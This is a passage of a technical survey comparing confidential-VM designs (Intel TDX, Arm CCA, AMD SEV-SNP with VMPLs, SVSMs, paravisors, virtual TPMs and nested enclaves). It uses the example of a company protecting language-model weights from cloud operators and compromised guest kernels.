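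Like SGX on current servers, TDX marks each 64-byte line of protected memory with an owner bit. A write with a TDX key sets the bit, and any other write clears it. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is set, it gets zeros, so it cannot see the ciphertext. Overwriting the line clears the bit, and the guest's next read then triggers an exit to the TDX module, which can shut the guest down. The hypervisor can therefore destroy the guest's data but can't make the guest use an altered version. Intel accepts this because it does not promise that TDX will keep the guest running.

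A stronger setting adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line, which can also reveal changes made by someone with access to the memory chips. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. Like SGX's optional integrity mode, the code does not stop physical replay, as Intel acknowledges.

TDX controls address translation by giving each guest two sets of tables. The hypervisor maintains the shared tables, which cover memory that the guest has chosen to share. Only the module can change the secure tables, which cover private memory. A bit in the guest-physical address selects the set the processor uses. The module also records the owner and type of every physical page that TDX may use, so that it does not give the same page to two guests.

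The launch measurement is a SHA-384 hash that covers the address and contents of each initial page, in blocks of 256 bytes. These pages normally contain only the guest's firmware. Four further registers record what loads afterwards. To add a value $v$ to register $R_i$, the module computes

$$R_i \leftarrow \mathrm{SHA384}(R_i \,\|\, v)$$

where $\|$ means that one value follows the other. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The firmware records its configuration in the first register and the kernel and boot settings in the second, and the operating system can record applications in the third. The company's key server can thus check the kernel and serving script as well as the firmware, provided that each stage measures the next one before running it. The module puts all these values into a report, which an SGX enclave on the host signs.

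Writing the trusted layer as software makes it easier to extend, but the layer has grown as features have been added. Intel's (2026) base specification for the TDX module is 221 pages long. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) count 34,862 more lines of code in version 1.5 of the module than in version 1.0, although 8,034 of these are definitions and tables. The new features include moving a running guest between machines.

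Swidowski and colleagues at Google, working with Intel, found five flaws in TDX. One let a hypervisor fully compromise a guest, and the other four let a malicious hypervisor or guest read the TDX module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The team could not review the code that checks the platform's configuration. They describe that code as undocumented, closed source and complex, and Google would have to trust it to use TDX.

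### Arm CCA: separate worlds for separate software

Arm processors have long been able to divide software into a normal world, for ordinary operating systems and hypervisors, and a secure world, usually reserved for the device maker's services. CCA adds a realm world, which holds confidential virtual machines that Arm calls realms, and a root world, which holds the monitor, a small program that runs with the highest privilege.

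A granule protection table records which world each 4 KB page, or granule, belongs to. Only the monitor can change it, and the hardware checks it on every memory access. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, list what each world can reach:

| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
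| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hypervisor runs in the normal world, so it can't access the company's weights once they are in realm memory. If it tries, the hardware raises a fault.

All realms belong to the same world, so the table doesn't separate one from another. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), firmware that runs in the realm world with more privilege than the realms, separates them by keeping the tables that translate each realm's addresses into physical ones. *ACAI* (2023) points out that every realm has to trust both the RMM and the monitor. If the company's realm shares a server with a competitor's, a bug in the RMM could expose the company's weights even if the hardware table is working correctly.

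The hypervisor still selects which memory to give a realm. It first sends the RMM a request to transfer a page to the realm world. The RMM checks that the page is in normal memory and has the monitor update the granule protection table, which removes the hypervisor's access to the page. The hypervisor then requests that the RMM map the page at an address in a particular realm. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) sets out the conditions for the first request as formal rules that a verification tool can check against the firmware.

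At launch, the RMM computes a Realm Initial Measurement from the realm's configuration and the initial contents of its memory. The realm can later request a signed token that contains this measurement and a description of the platform.

Abdollahi and colleagues argue that CCA is easier to extend than the other two designs because it relies mostly on firmware and needs little hardware support. They changed the firmware to let two realms share private memory, without changing the hardware design. A company running the same model in two realms could then keep a single copy of the weights. In their tests, sharing a language model between two realms reduced memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%. They think SEV-SNP might need new hardware to do the same.

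### One remapping attack on three designs

SEVered is a useful test of all three designs. Suppose the company's status page is at guest-physical address $A$, in physical page $X$, and some of the weights are at address $B$, in physical page $Y$. To carry out the attack, the hypervisor must make the guest read from $Y$ when it uses address $A$. On the first two versions of SEV, it can do this by editing one table entry.

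On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can still make that edit. When the web server reads from $A$, the processor follows the altered table to $Y$ and looks up the RMP entry for that page. The entry contains the correct guest but the address $B$, so the processor blocks the read. The hypervisor might then use `RMPUPDATE` to change the address in that entry to $A$. But this clears the validated bit, so the next read raises an exception in the guest. The guest kernel has already validated $A$, so it can detect that the hypervisor is misbehaving and shut down.

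On TDX, the hypervisor can't make the edit, because $A$ is a private address and its translation is in the secure tables. According to a Linux patch series on Patchew, ordinary instructions can't read or write the entries in those tables, so the hypervisor has to request the change from the module. The module rejects the request because its records list $Y$ as already in use. If the hypervisor tries to overwrite the secure tables in memory, the write clears their owner bits, and the hardware detects the damage at the next protected read. The hypervisor controls the shared tables, but the processor uses those only for addresses that the guest has marked as shared. The hypervisor could also offer the guest a fresh page at $A$, which the guest would have to accept before using it.

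On CCA, the translation tables are in realm memory, so a direct write by the hypervisor causes a granule protection fault. The hypervisor must instead request that the RMM map $Y$ at $A$. The RMM maps only pages that the hypervisor has handed over and that are not already in use. It rejects the request because $Y$ is in use.

AMD lets the hypervisor manage the page tables and checks each translation before the processor uses it. These checks are mostly in hardware, though they depend on the guest kernel to validate its pages correctly. Intel and Arm use trusted software to manage the tables for private memory and check each change the hypervisor requests. That software has to interpret requests from a hostile hypervisor, and a mistake there can undo the protection, as Google's findings show. AMD has some of the same risk, because the firmware on its secure processor also takes requests from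 the hypervisor for tasks such as launching guests and swapping their pages to disk.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces isolation | Processor hardware, with firmware on a separate secure processor | A signed software module on the main cores, with processor hardware | The monitor and the RMM, with hardware checks on every access |
| Who maintains the tables for private memory | Hypervisor | TDX module | RMM |
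| What the host gets if it reads a private page | Ciphertext, unless the processor hides it | Zeros | A fault |
| What the launch measurement covers | Contents, addresses and types of the initial pages | Contents and addresses of the initial pages | Configuration and initial memory |
| Integrity protection of memory | RMP blocks writes by the host; guest validates each page | Owner bit reveals writes by the host; guest accepts each page; optional code reveals most physical changes | Granule check blocks writes by the host; RMM controls mappings |

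### The price: trusting a guest operating system

Supporters of whole-VM isolation accept that the guest's operating system is part of the trusted computing base. SEV-SNP treats the virtual machine as fully trusted and leaves it to protect its own interfaces. If an attacker sends the company's server a network packet that exploits a flaw in its Linux kernel, memory encryption does not help, because the processor decrypts the weights for the guest, which the attacker now controls. The launch measurement doesn't change either, because the guest started with the right kernel.

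Kaplan and colleagues at AMD say that the Linux kernel grew from under 200,000 lines to almost 22 million, and that a typical system loads close to 5.5 MB of kernel code, any of which could contain a flaw that compromises the system. They use these figures to argue that customers should not have to trust the software beneath their virtual machines. But a customer who runs Linux in a CVM brings the same kernel inside the boundary. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) puts the operating system in an SEV guest at 25 million lines or more, compared with about half a million for the monitor on an Arm machine.

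The line counts overstate the exposure somewhat, since much of the Linux source code is drivers for hardware that a cloud guest never uses. The 5.5 MB of loaded code is a better measure, and a guest with few devices may load less. Even so, nobody at the company will read all of it, though they could read the key server's few thousand lines.

But the company would have to trust such a kernel even on a server in its own office. Moving to a CVM means trusting the processor maker's components, but no longer the operator's hypervisor, firmware and administrators. This seems worthwhile for the model server, because PyTorch needs a large amount of operating system code wherever it runs. It is a poor choice for the key server, which gains little from a full Linux system and would inherit its flaws. AMD, Intel and Arm have since added ways to divide a guest (VMPLs, TD partitioning and planes), so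 that a flaw in the kernel need not expose everything.

The guest operating system also has more to do than on an ordinary server. It has to encrypt the disk, because CVMs protect data only while it is in use. The hypervisor still supplies interrupts and device data, so the guest's drivers have to cope with malicious input. Linux guests on TDX allow only a limited set of drivers that have been hardened against it. PyTorch and the serving script can therefore run unmodified, but the operating system underneath them has to change.

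### What a customer can buy

SEV-SNP has been on sale the longest of the three. AMD began shipping it in early 2021 with the third generation of EPYC processors, and Communications of the ACM reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud all use it. Newer generations add features, so a customer needs to know which processor a cloud service runs on, as well as which technology it uses. AMD's feature list for the EPYC 9006 series, for example, includes mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks but doesn't identify the attacks.

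TDX is also available from major cloud providers. Intel first offered it as a private preview on fourth-generation Xeon processors and made it publicly available with the fifth generation. Intel now lists support on every generation from the fourth onwards and on a few third-generation models. Xeon 6 processors encrypt memory with 256-bit keys, up from 128-bit keys in earlier generations.

Arm CCA is much less established. Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that cloud providers had already adopted SEV-SNP and TDX, while CCA was "expected to be deployed" on cloud servers and edge devices. They ran their experiments on prototypes, so their measurements are weak evidence of how a commercial CCA server would perform. Even with processors that support CCA, a cloud provider has to install the RMM, adapt its hypervisor and offer realms for rent before customers can use it. For a company that wants to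 rent a CVM in late 2026, SEV-SNP and TDX are the established choices, and CCA is worth considering only if a provider can confirm that it has the processors and offers the service.

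## The case for dividing a confidential VM inside: VMPLs, SVSM, paravisors and planes

An ordinary virtual machine gets most of its devices from the hypervisor. Its clock, disks and network card are software that the operator runs, and so is its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which on a physical computer is a small security chip. The TPM records hashes of the software that starts up, and can hold back the disk encryption key if those hashes are wrong. Rödel (2026), in *Secure boot with coconut svsm*, points out that a guest that no longer trusts the hypervisor can't trust any of these devices. The guest can encrypt data before it reaches the operator's disk or network, but that doesn't help with the TPM. A TPM is useful only if nobody else can read its keys or rewrite its records, and an operator who runs it in software can do both.

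A trusted component also has to handle a running guest's state if the provider wants to move the guest to another machine. Guests that are not enlightened need other software to deal with the hostile hypervisor for them. Oo's *OpenHCL* includes Windows and older versions of Linux among these guests.

The guest kernel could do some of this work, but then anyone who broke into the kernel would also get the TPM's keys. The services can instead run inside the CVM in a separate privilege layer that neither the host nor the guest kernel can access.

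### AMD's four levels

SEV-SNP divides a guest into four virtual machine privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. These are separate from the usual division between a kernel and its programs. A Linux kernel at VMPL2 still runs in kernel mode and still controls PyTorch, but it can't access memory that VMPL0 has withheld from it. All four levels share one set of guest-physical addresses, as *PS-UIE* (2026) explains, but each level has its own access permissions for those addresses.

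The permissions are in the reverse map table, the same table that records which guest owns each 4 KB page. Each entry has a set of read, write and execute bits for every level, and the processor raises an exception if the current level lacks the permission it needs. When a guest validates a page, VMPL0 gets full access and the other levels get none. VMPL0 then grants access with the `RMPADJUST` instruction. If $P_i(s)$ is the set of permissions that level $i$ has on page $s$, level $i$ can set the permissions of level $j$ only if

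$$j > i \quad \text{and} \quad P_j(s) \subseteq P_i(s)$$

No level can therefore raise its own permissions or grant permissions it doesn't have. The launch measurement includes the permissions on each initial page, so the host can't load the trusted software with its pages open to the kernel without changing the measurement.

Suppose the language-model company's guest has a virtual TPM at VMPL0 and Linux at VMPL2. The software at VMPL0 gives Linux access to the 14 GB of weights, because PyTorch needs them, but not to the TPM's keys. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Linux gets the weights but not the keys. Dividing the guest protects only what the company can move out of memory that Linux can access.

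Only software at VMPL0 can accept a page of memory with `PVALIDATE` or create a save area, the protected page that holds a virtual processor's registers while it isn't running. Each save area belongs to one level, so a kernel that could create its own could start code at VMPL0. A kernel at VMPL2 has to request both operations from the software at VMPL0, which AMD calls the secure VM service module (SVSM). A guest can also run its kernel at VMPL0 without an SVSM. Asad and colleagues call this simpler to operate, but a kernel exploit then gives the attacker every privilege in the guest.

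### A call to the SVSM and back

An AMD guest can't switch levels by itself. It has to exit to the hypervisor, which restarts the virtual processor at another level, so an untrusted party stands in the middle of every call. Suppose the kernel needs the SVSM to validate a new page:

1. The kernel puts its request in registers and sets a "pending" flag in private memory.
2. It writes a request to switch levels in the page it shares with the hypervisor, then exits. The processor encrypts the kernel's registers into the save area for VMPL2.
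3. The hypervisor executes `VMRUN`, the instruction that starts a virtual processor, and points it at the save area for VMPL0.
4. The SVSM checks that a call is pending and reads the request from the kernel's save area. If its policy allows the operation, it validates the page, writes the result and clears the flag.
5. The SVSM exits, and the hypervisor restarts the kernel at VMPL2. The kernel checks the flag. If it is still set, the SVSM never ran, and the kernel tries again.

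The hypervisor can delay the call, prevent the SVSM from running, and observe when calls happen. It can't read or change the request, which stays in encrypted memory.

The secure processor also has to distinguish between the levels, so at launch it places four secret keys in the guest's memory, one for each level. A level uses its own key to request an attestation report, and the report includes the requester's level. After starting up, the SVSM erases the VMPL0 key from the page where the guest kernel could find it, so the kernel can't obtain a report marked VMPL0.

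The SVSM runs at VMPL0, which has full access to the guest's memory by default, so a flaw in the SVSM is worse than one in the kernel. An attacker who takes over the SVSM gets the TPM's keys, the weights and the prompts.

### Partitions and planes

Intel's equivalent is TD partitioning, in which one layer of the protected guest acts as an inner hypervisor and can run up to three virtual machines nested inside the same trust domain. The trusted services run in the inner hypervisor and the operating system runs in a nested machine. Arm divides a realm into planes, with the trusted services in plane 0 and the operating system in another plane.

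Rödel describes two practical differences from AMD's design. The first is that switching on Intel and Arm happens inside the protected guest, without involving the hypervisor. Intel's TDX module or Arm's Realm Management Monitor performs the switch. This removes the host from the process but gives more work to firmware that every guest on the machine has to trust, and Google has already found flaws in Intel's version.

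The other difference is where control goes when the operating system executes an instruction that a hypervisor would normally handle. Intel and Arm send the event to the trusted layer, while AMD sends it to the guest kernel unless the guest uses ReflectVC, which redirects it to VMPL0. Another feature, alternate injection, lets VMPL0 deliver interrupts to the less privileged levels. With both features, software at VMPL0 can emulate a complete device, and the kernel needs no special code to work with it.

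| | AMD VMPLs | Intel TD partitioning | Arm planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four levels in one guest | One inner hypervisor and up to three nested VMs | Plane 0 and other planes in one realm |
| Trusted services run in | VMPL0 | The inner hypervisor | Plane 0 |
| Operating system runs in | Usually VMPL2 | A nested VM | Another plane |
| What switches layers | The host's hypervisor, at the guest's request | The TDX module | The RMM |
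| Events the kernel can't handle go to | The kernel itself, or VMPL0 with ReflectVC | The inner hypervisor | Plane 0 |

### From a few services to a small hypervisor

Software in the most privileged layer varies in how much it does for the guest kernel. An SVSM in the narrow sense serves a kernel that is adapted to run in a CVM and calls it for particular tasks. A paravisor also takes over work that the kernel would otherwise do itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* places both on a spectrum, from a fully enlightened kernel with no helper to a paravisor that can run a kernel with no support for memory encryption.

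Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, supports a paravisor on both AMD and Intel processors that falls somewhere in the middle of that spectrum. The paravisor encrypts the guest's memory before Linux starts, emulates the TPM and an interrupt controller, and blocks interrupts that a real processor would never deliver at that moment. It also handles the exceptions that SEV-SNP and TDX raise, so Linux doesn't need its own handlers for them, but Linux still has to mark the memory that it shares with the host. No standard defines what a paravisor provides or how a kernel can find out, so Linux's developers have hard-coded which tasks Microsoft's paravisor handles and which are left to Linux.

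COCONUT-SVSM is the main open-source SVSM. Rödel (2023) announced it in March of that year in *COCONUT Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP*. It is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and had about 11,500 lines later that year, according to KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM*. A Linux guest's kernel has 25 million lines, more than 2,000 times as many, though the services that COCONUT-SVSM hosts add their own libraries.

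The virtual TPM is COCONUT-SVSM's most important service so far. The project plans to run services as separate user-mode programs, so that a flaw in the TPM code would not immediately expose the rest of VMPL0. It also plans to add storage that survives a restart, a full paravisor mode and a way to prevent the guest from validating a page twice. Rödel suggests that COCONUT-SVSM could later check data from the host's disks and network cards before Linux receives it. Linux's drivers would then need less hardening against a malicious host.

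Live migration has made less progress. *Intel TDX Demystified* lists it and the virtual TPM as uses for AMD's original Linux SVSM. For COCONUT-SVSM, however, slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference list it only as a possible next step, and the project's development plan doesn't include it.

Microsoft's OpenHCL is a paravisor built from a Linux kernel and user-mode programs written in Rust. It can present a virtual disk in the standard form an old operating system expects and translate the requests for the host. Microsoft released the source code in late 2024, after five years of work, with support for SEV-SNP and TDX and a plan to add Arm CCA, according to Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs*. Microsoft reported that more than 1.5 million Azure virtual machines had run with OpenHCL in a single month, but these used a new line of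 Azure servers, and it described confidential VMs as a future use. The number is therefore good evidence that OpenHCL is stable, but weaker evidence that it can withstand attacks from the host.

Using Linux inside the paravisor avoids the need to write a lot of new driver code, but it adds a second Linux kernel to the trusted computing base, in the most privileged layer. This kernel can leave out most of Linux's drivers and features, so it should be much smaller than the guest's, but it will still be much harder to review than COCONUT-SVSM.

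Research systems have explored both approaches. Hecate (Ge, Kuo and Cui, 2022) is a small hypervisor that runs at VMPL0 so that a company can move existing servers to an untrusted cloud without modifying their operating systems. VeriSMo (Zhou et al., 2024) is a security module for SEV-SNP with machine-checked proofs that its code is correct and protects the guest's secrets. The proofs were difficult because the hypervisor can interrupt the module at any point and change the state of the hardware around it, so Zhou and colleagues proved the module's own behavior separately from the hypervisor's interference. In the process, they found a requirement for keeping guest memory confidential that AMD's SVSM had overlooked. *The Road to Trust* (2024) and *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) use VMPLs to recreate enclaves within a CVM.

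Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a code review, and it suits a module of this size. But it holds only if the researchers described the processor correctly, and it would not have stopped the attack that extracted attestation secrets from AMD's Milan chips. COCONUT-SVSM's developers have begun to verify parts of their code with Verus, the tool that Zhou and colleagues used.

### Linux and KVM support in 2026

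A Linux guest can already run above a paravisor on Hyper-V, but host support in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is less advanced. KVM had no support for VMPLs in 2024, according to KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM on KVM*. KVM's maintainer, Paolo Bonzini, posted a first draft of this support, *KVM: VM planes*, in April 2025. KVM's developers borrowed Arm's word "plane" as a general name for AMD's levels, Intel's partitions, Arm's planes and a similar feature of Hyper-V. Bonzini (2026) explains in a patch to KVM's documentation that in all four, the virtual processor has several copies of its register state and some way to switch between them.

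In June 2026 Rödel posted 60 patches, *KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support*, that let KVM run COCONUT-SVSM at VMPL0 and Linux at VMPL2. The patches add 2,460 lines to the kernel and remove 630. They don't yet support a common mechanism for delivering device interrupts quickly, and an automated test triggered a kernel warning within days. QEMU, the program that normally launches KVM guests, needs matching changes.

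Developers were still discussing the design in mid-July. AMD's levels can share one address space on the host because the guest manages the permissions itself, but Hyper-V's feature needs separate address spaces. The big question, according to Bottomley (2026), was how to provide them. In the meantime, COCONUT-SVSM users have to install modified versions of the host kernel, QEMU and the guest firmware, according to its installation guide. A specialist can do that on a test server, but a cloud provider would probably be reluctant to maintain its own version of KVM across thousands of machines.

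### A virtual TPM, from guest to verifier

SEV-SNP's launch measurement covers only the first pages that the host loads. The language-model company wants its key server to check more, including the serving script and the PyTorch libraries, before releasing the key to the weights. On an ordinary server, the company would use a TPM, which has registers that software can add hashes to but can't overwrite. SEV-SNP has no such registers, although TDX has four built in.

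In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Narayanan, Almási and colleagues put a virtual TPM in AMD's original Linux SVSM. They added about 1,500 lines of Rust, a small C library, a cryptography library and Microsoft's reference TPM code.

**Creating the TPM.** The SVSM starts before anything else in the guest. It uses the processor's random number instructions, which the host can't influence, to create a new key pair for the TPM, called the endorsement key. A physical TPM comes with a certificate from its manufacturer to prove that this key is genuine. The virtual one has no manufacturer, so the SVSM requests an attestation report from the secure processor and includes a hash of the public endorsement key $EK$. The result is

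$$\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{AMD}}\big(M,\ \mathrm{VMPL} = 0,\ \mathrm{hash}(EK)\big)$$

where $M$ is the launch measurement, which covers the SVSM and its TPM code. The SVSM stores this report in the place where software would normally look for the manufacturer's certificate.

**Recording the software.** The firmware and kernel hash each component as they load it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture continues this after boot, and the company configures it to include the serving script. For every hash, the kernel writes a command to a page of private memory and exits to the hypervisor, which switches to VMPL0. The SVSM reads the command, updates the register and writes its reply to the same page. Linux also keeps a log of each file and its hash.

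**Registering the TPM.** Narayanan and colleagues used Keylime, an open-source attestation system. Its agent runs in the guest and sends a remote registrar the attestation report, the TPM's endorsement key and a second key that the TPM will use for signing. The registrar checks AMD's signature, the measurement, the privilege level and the hash of the endorsement key. It then sends a secret that only the TPM holding both keys can recover, which ties the signing key to that TPM.

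To check the guest, Keylime's verifier sends the agent a fresh random number. The agent forwards it to the TPM, which signs the number together with the current register values. The signed result is called a quote, and the agent returns it with the log. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares every file's hash with the company's list. If an administrator at the company has installed the wrong version of the serving script, its hash won't be on the list, and the key server can withhold the key.

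Suppose an attacker takes over the guest's kernel and sends all TPM commands to a fake TPM that returns whatever the attacker chooses. The fake doesn't have the registered signing key, so its quotes fail verification. If the attacker registers again with the fake's keys, the hash in the stored report doesn't match them. The attacker can get a new report with the right hash, but it will show the kernel's level instead of VMPL0. The host might also start the guest without an SVSM, with the kernel at VMPL0, but this changes $M$.

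These checks do not detect an attacker who exploits the kernel in memory without changing any files. Linux measures files when it loads them, so the quote would look normal while the attacker copied the weights. Narayanan and colleagues exclude such attacks. Their TPM also depends heavily on the CPU's random number instructions, and they note that a past AMD bug made one of them return the same value every time.

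A TPM hosted in the SVSM was faster than one that QEMU provides to an ordinary virtual machine. On a server with AMD's Milan processors, it read the registers and produced a quote five times as fast, and updated a register 1.8 times as fast. Each command exits to the hypervisor in either design, but QEMU's TPM then has to pass it on to a separate program. The tests timed whole commands, so they don't isolate the time spent switching levels. That time matters little for a TPM, which a guest uses mainly at boot, but could matter a great deal for a paravisor that handles every disk request.

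The TPM creates new keys at each boot and discards the old ones, so it doesn't have to store its state on a disk that the operator controls. But the company then can't tie its disk encryption key to the TPM in advance. In Narayanan and colleagues' design, the owner encrypts an intermediate key for the new TPM after each successful attestation. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) describes another approach, in which the SVSM contacts an attestation server before Linux boots and receives a key that unlocks its saved state. In early 2026, COCONUT-SVSM's TPM still created a new endorsement key at every boot.

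### Who controls the most privileged layer

In this example, the company chose the SVSM and knew what its measurement should be. On a public cloud, the provider usually supplies the software that starts first in a CVM. If that software stays in the most privileged layer, the provider has written the code with the most access to the guest, a situation confidential computing was supposed to end.

In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined CVMs from the three largest cloud providers and found this problem in varying degrees. It was clearest at Microsoft Azure, whose SEV-SNP guests ran above a closed-source paravisor. The guest could not request an attestation report from the processor. The paravisor requested one at boot and stored it in the virtual TPM, so a customer could not include a random number to show that the report was new. The virtual TPM was also part of the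 paravisor, and Azure issued the certificate for its signing key. A customer could check a quote's signature, but had to trust Azure's code to have recorded the right values.

Amazon and Google let the guest request reports directly, but customers still had to trust the provider's software:

| | Azure, SEV-SNP | AWS, SEV-SNP | Google, SEV-SNP | Google, TDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest gets reports directly from the hardware | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
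| Customer can rebuild the firmware and match its hash | No | Yes | No | No |
| Runtime measurements without a TPM outside the guest | Yes, by the closed paravisor | No | No | Yes, by the closed firmware |
| Customer can supply the firmware | No | No | No | No |

Amazon's firmware was open source, and a customer could reproduce its measurement. But that measurement did not include the operating system, which a closed-source Amazon tool modified before launch. None of the services met the condition that a customer need trust only the hardware maker. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that using these services is, strictly speaking, superfluous.

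Even a closed paravisor stops an administrator from dumping a guest's memory with a single command, because the operator would first have to build and install a version with a backdoor. But Baumann and colleagues objected to trusting a hypervisor because anyone who can patch it can also add a backdoor, and the same is true of a paravisor. Unless customers can rebuild the software, their protection depends on how well the provider controls its own releases. This helps against a rogue employee, but hardly at all against the provider itself or a court that can compel it.

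Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that legal duties, such as those under the US CLOUD Act, which can require providers to hand over data, may partly explain these designs. They also mention practical limits on letting customers supply firmware. Some customers don't mind trusting the cloud. For example, drug companies that pool their data may worry mainly about one another.

### Ways to take the operator back out

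One response is to publish the source code, as Microsoft did with OpenHCL. This lets outsiders look for flaws and backdoors, but it doesn't show that the server runs the published code. When Eisoldt and colleagues wrote, Azure's confidential VMs still used the older, closed-source paravisor.

Reproducible builds close that gap. If anyone can compile the source and get exactly the same file, a customer can calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Asad and colleagues warn that a single timestamp in the file or an unpinned library version changes the hash. As with an enclave, a matching hash gives little assurance if nobody has reviewed the code.

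The most complete answer is for customers to supply the module themselves, as in Narayanan and colleagues' design. SEV-SNP also lets a guest's owner sign the expected measurement in advance, in what AMD calls an identity block, so that the check happens at launch rather than after the guest has run. None of the SEV-SNP services in the 2025 study allowed this. According to the documentation for Constellation, a system for running clusters of CVMs, Azure customers could supply their own firmware in a limited preview.

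A customer-supplied module should not endanger the host, which has to defend itself against a malicious paravisor as it does against any malicious guest. The drawbacks are mostly practical. The provider has to support software it didn't write, and the customer has to install security fixes promptly. For the language-model company, a small open-source SVSM with a reproducible build would be worth that effort. If its provider offers only a closed paravisor, the company should count the provider among the parties it trusts.

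## Enclaves and minimal guests inside confidential VMs

An SVSM can keep a TPM's keys away from a compromised Linux kernel, but the kernel can still read the model's weights, because PyTorch runs on top of it. Researchers have tried two solutions. One puts the program in an enclave inside the CVM, so the guest kernel can't read its memory. The other replaces Linux with a much smaller or safer kernel.

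### The attacker inside the guest

A plain CVM protects the company only from software outside the guest. Suppose the company runs its model server on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and hires a contractor to administer it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use the command `kubectl exec` to get into a CVM and act as its root user. The contractor could then copy the weights out of PyTorch's memory.

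An outsider who takes over the guest kernel gets the same access. Ahmad, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Veil*, assume an attacker will eventually do this through network packets or the guest's communication with the hypervisor. They note that people discover hundreds of vulnerabilities in Linux each year.

The contractor uses a kernel that works as designed, while the outsider has broken it. A defense can stop one and not the other.

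### Enclaves on AMD's privilege layers

Veil and NestedSGX (described in *The Road to Trust*) both run a small security monitor at VMPL0, AMD's most privileged VM privilege level. Linux runs at a less privileged level, and the monitor prevents it from accessing the enclaves' memory.

Veil uses all four levels. The monitor runs at VMPL0, its services at VMPL1, enclaves at VMPL2, and Linux and ordinary programs at VMPL3. As with SGX, the untrusted operating system loads the program. Veil then removes Linux's access to the program's pages and makes a protected copy of its page tables. It also checks that no other enclave uses the same physical pages, since all enclaves share VMPL2 and could otherwise read one another's data.

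The program enters the enclave by having the hypervisor switch the virtual processor to VMPL2, much as a kernel does when it calls an SVSM. When the enclave needs a file or a network connection, it copies the details of the system call into ordinary memory and switches back to the untrusted part of the program, which makes the call. If the contractor tried to read the weights from a root shell, the processor would block the access and the guest would halt. Ahmad and colleagues tried two attacks from the kernel, one on the monitor's page tables and one on protected kernel code, and the guest halted both times.

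NestedSGX imitates SGX more closely. Linux runs at VMPL1, and the monitor and the enclaves both run at VMPL0, the monitor in kernel mode and the enclaves in user mode. Where an SGX program would use `EENTER`, a NestedSGX program calls a driver in the Linux kernel. The driver requests a switch to VMPL0, where the monitor loads the enclave's own page tables and jumps to its fixed entry point. Because the enclaves share VMPL0 with the monitor, each entry needs one switch between levels instead of two, but only page tables separate an enclave from the monitor. *The Road to Trust* suggests moving the enclaves to VMPL1 if this is a concern.

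NestedSGX also lets the company's key server check an individual program. The monitor creates a signing key and ties it to an AMD attestation report marked VMPL0, as the virtual TPM does with its endorsement key. It then measures each enclave and signs the result with the new key. Veil's design includes a similar measurement, but its prototype doesn't implement the cryptography, so a remote customer could not yet verify a Veil enclave.

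### What the nested enclaves cost

A switch between levels took 7,135 cycles in Veil, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary virtual machine's exit to the hypervisor on the same server. Common system calls from an enclave took 3.3 to 7.1 times as long as usual. Five real programs, including a web server and two databases, ran 4.9% to 63.9% slower inside an enclave. Programs outside an enclave slowed by less than 2%.

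An empty call into a NestedSGX enclave and back took 33,584 cycles, about three times the 10,988 cycles on an Intel server with real SGX. It was far faster than in vSGX, an earlier system that put the enclave in a second virtual machine and needed about 1.5 milliseconds per call.

The reported slowdowns for whole programs are under 2% for work that mostly uses the processor and memory, 9.75% for a server handling encrypted connections, and 15.68% for the Redis database. These figures leave out much of the enclave software's overhead, because the baseline was the same software in Intel's simulation mode, which runs enclave code without protection but still includes that overhead. The first version of *NestedSGX* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also compared nested enclaves with running programs normally in the CVM. In that comparison, the SQLite database was 23.0% slower and the server handling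 encrypted connections was 35.9% slower. This comparison is more useful for a company deciding whether to move a program from a CVM into a nested enclave, although the code changed in the later version and may be faster.

Neither paper tested a GPU. A GPU's driver normally runs in the guest kernel, so weights sent to the GPU would pass through the code that these enclaves are meant to exclude. Nested enclaves seem better suited to the key server, which is small and doesn't need a GPU.

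### Trusting the kernel but not the administrator

EnclaveX's design covers AMD, Intel and Arm CVMs as well as confidential GPUs, and doesn't use VMPLs. The company first writes a policy listing the programs it will accept and gives it to an attestation service, which runs in its own protected environment. The CVM's boot measurement covers the guest kernel, including an added attestation module. The attestation service checks reports from the CVM and the GPU, then gives the module a signing key. When the model server runs, the module hashes it and signs the result. If the hash matches the policy, the service sends the model server its decryption keys.

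The contractor can still open a shell, but only the approved program gets the keys. An altered copy gets none because its hash won't match. EnclaveX also turns off the guest kernel's memory-dumping features, so the contractor can't use them to copy the running program's memory.

This enclave is weaker than the others. The program runs under SCONE, a system originally built for SGX enclaves, but in a simulation mode that relies on the CVM to protect memory and on the guest kernel to manage it. The processor therefore does not hide the program from that kernel. Schambach and colleagues include an attacker who controls the operating system in their threat model, but an attacker who exploited the guest kernel could read the weights. Protection against the contractor also depends on having closed every route by which root can read another program's memory.

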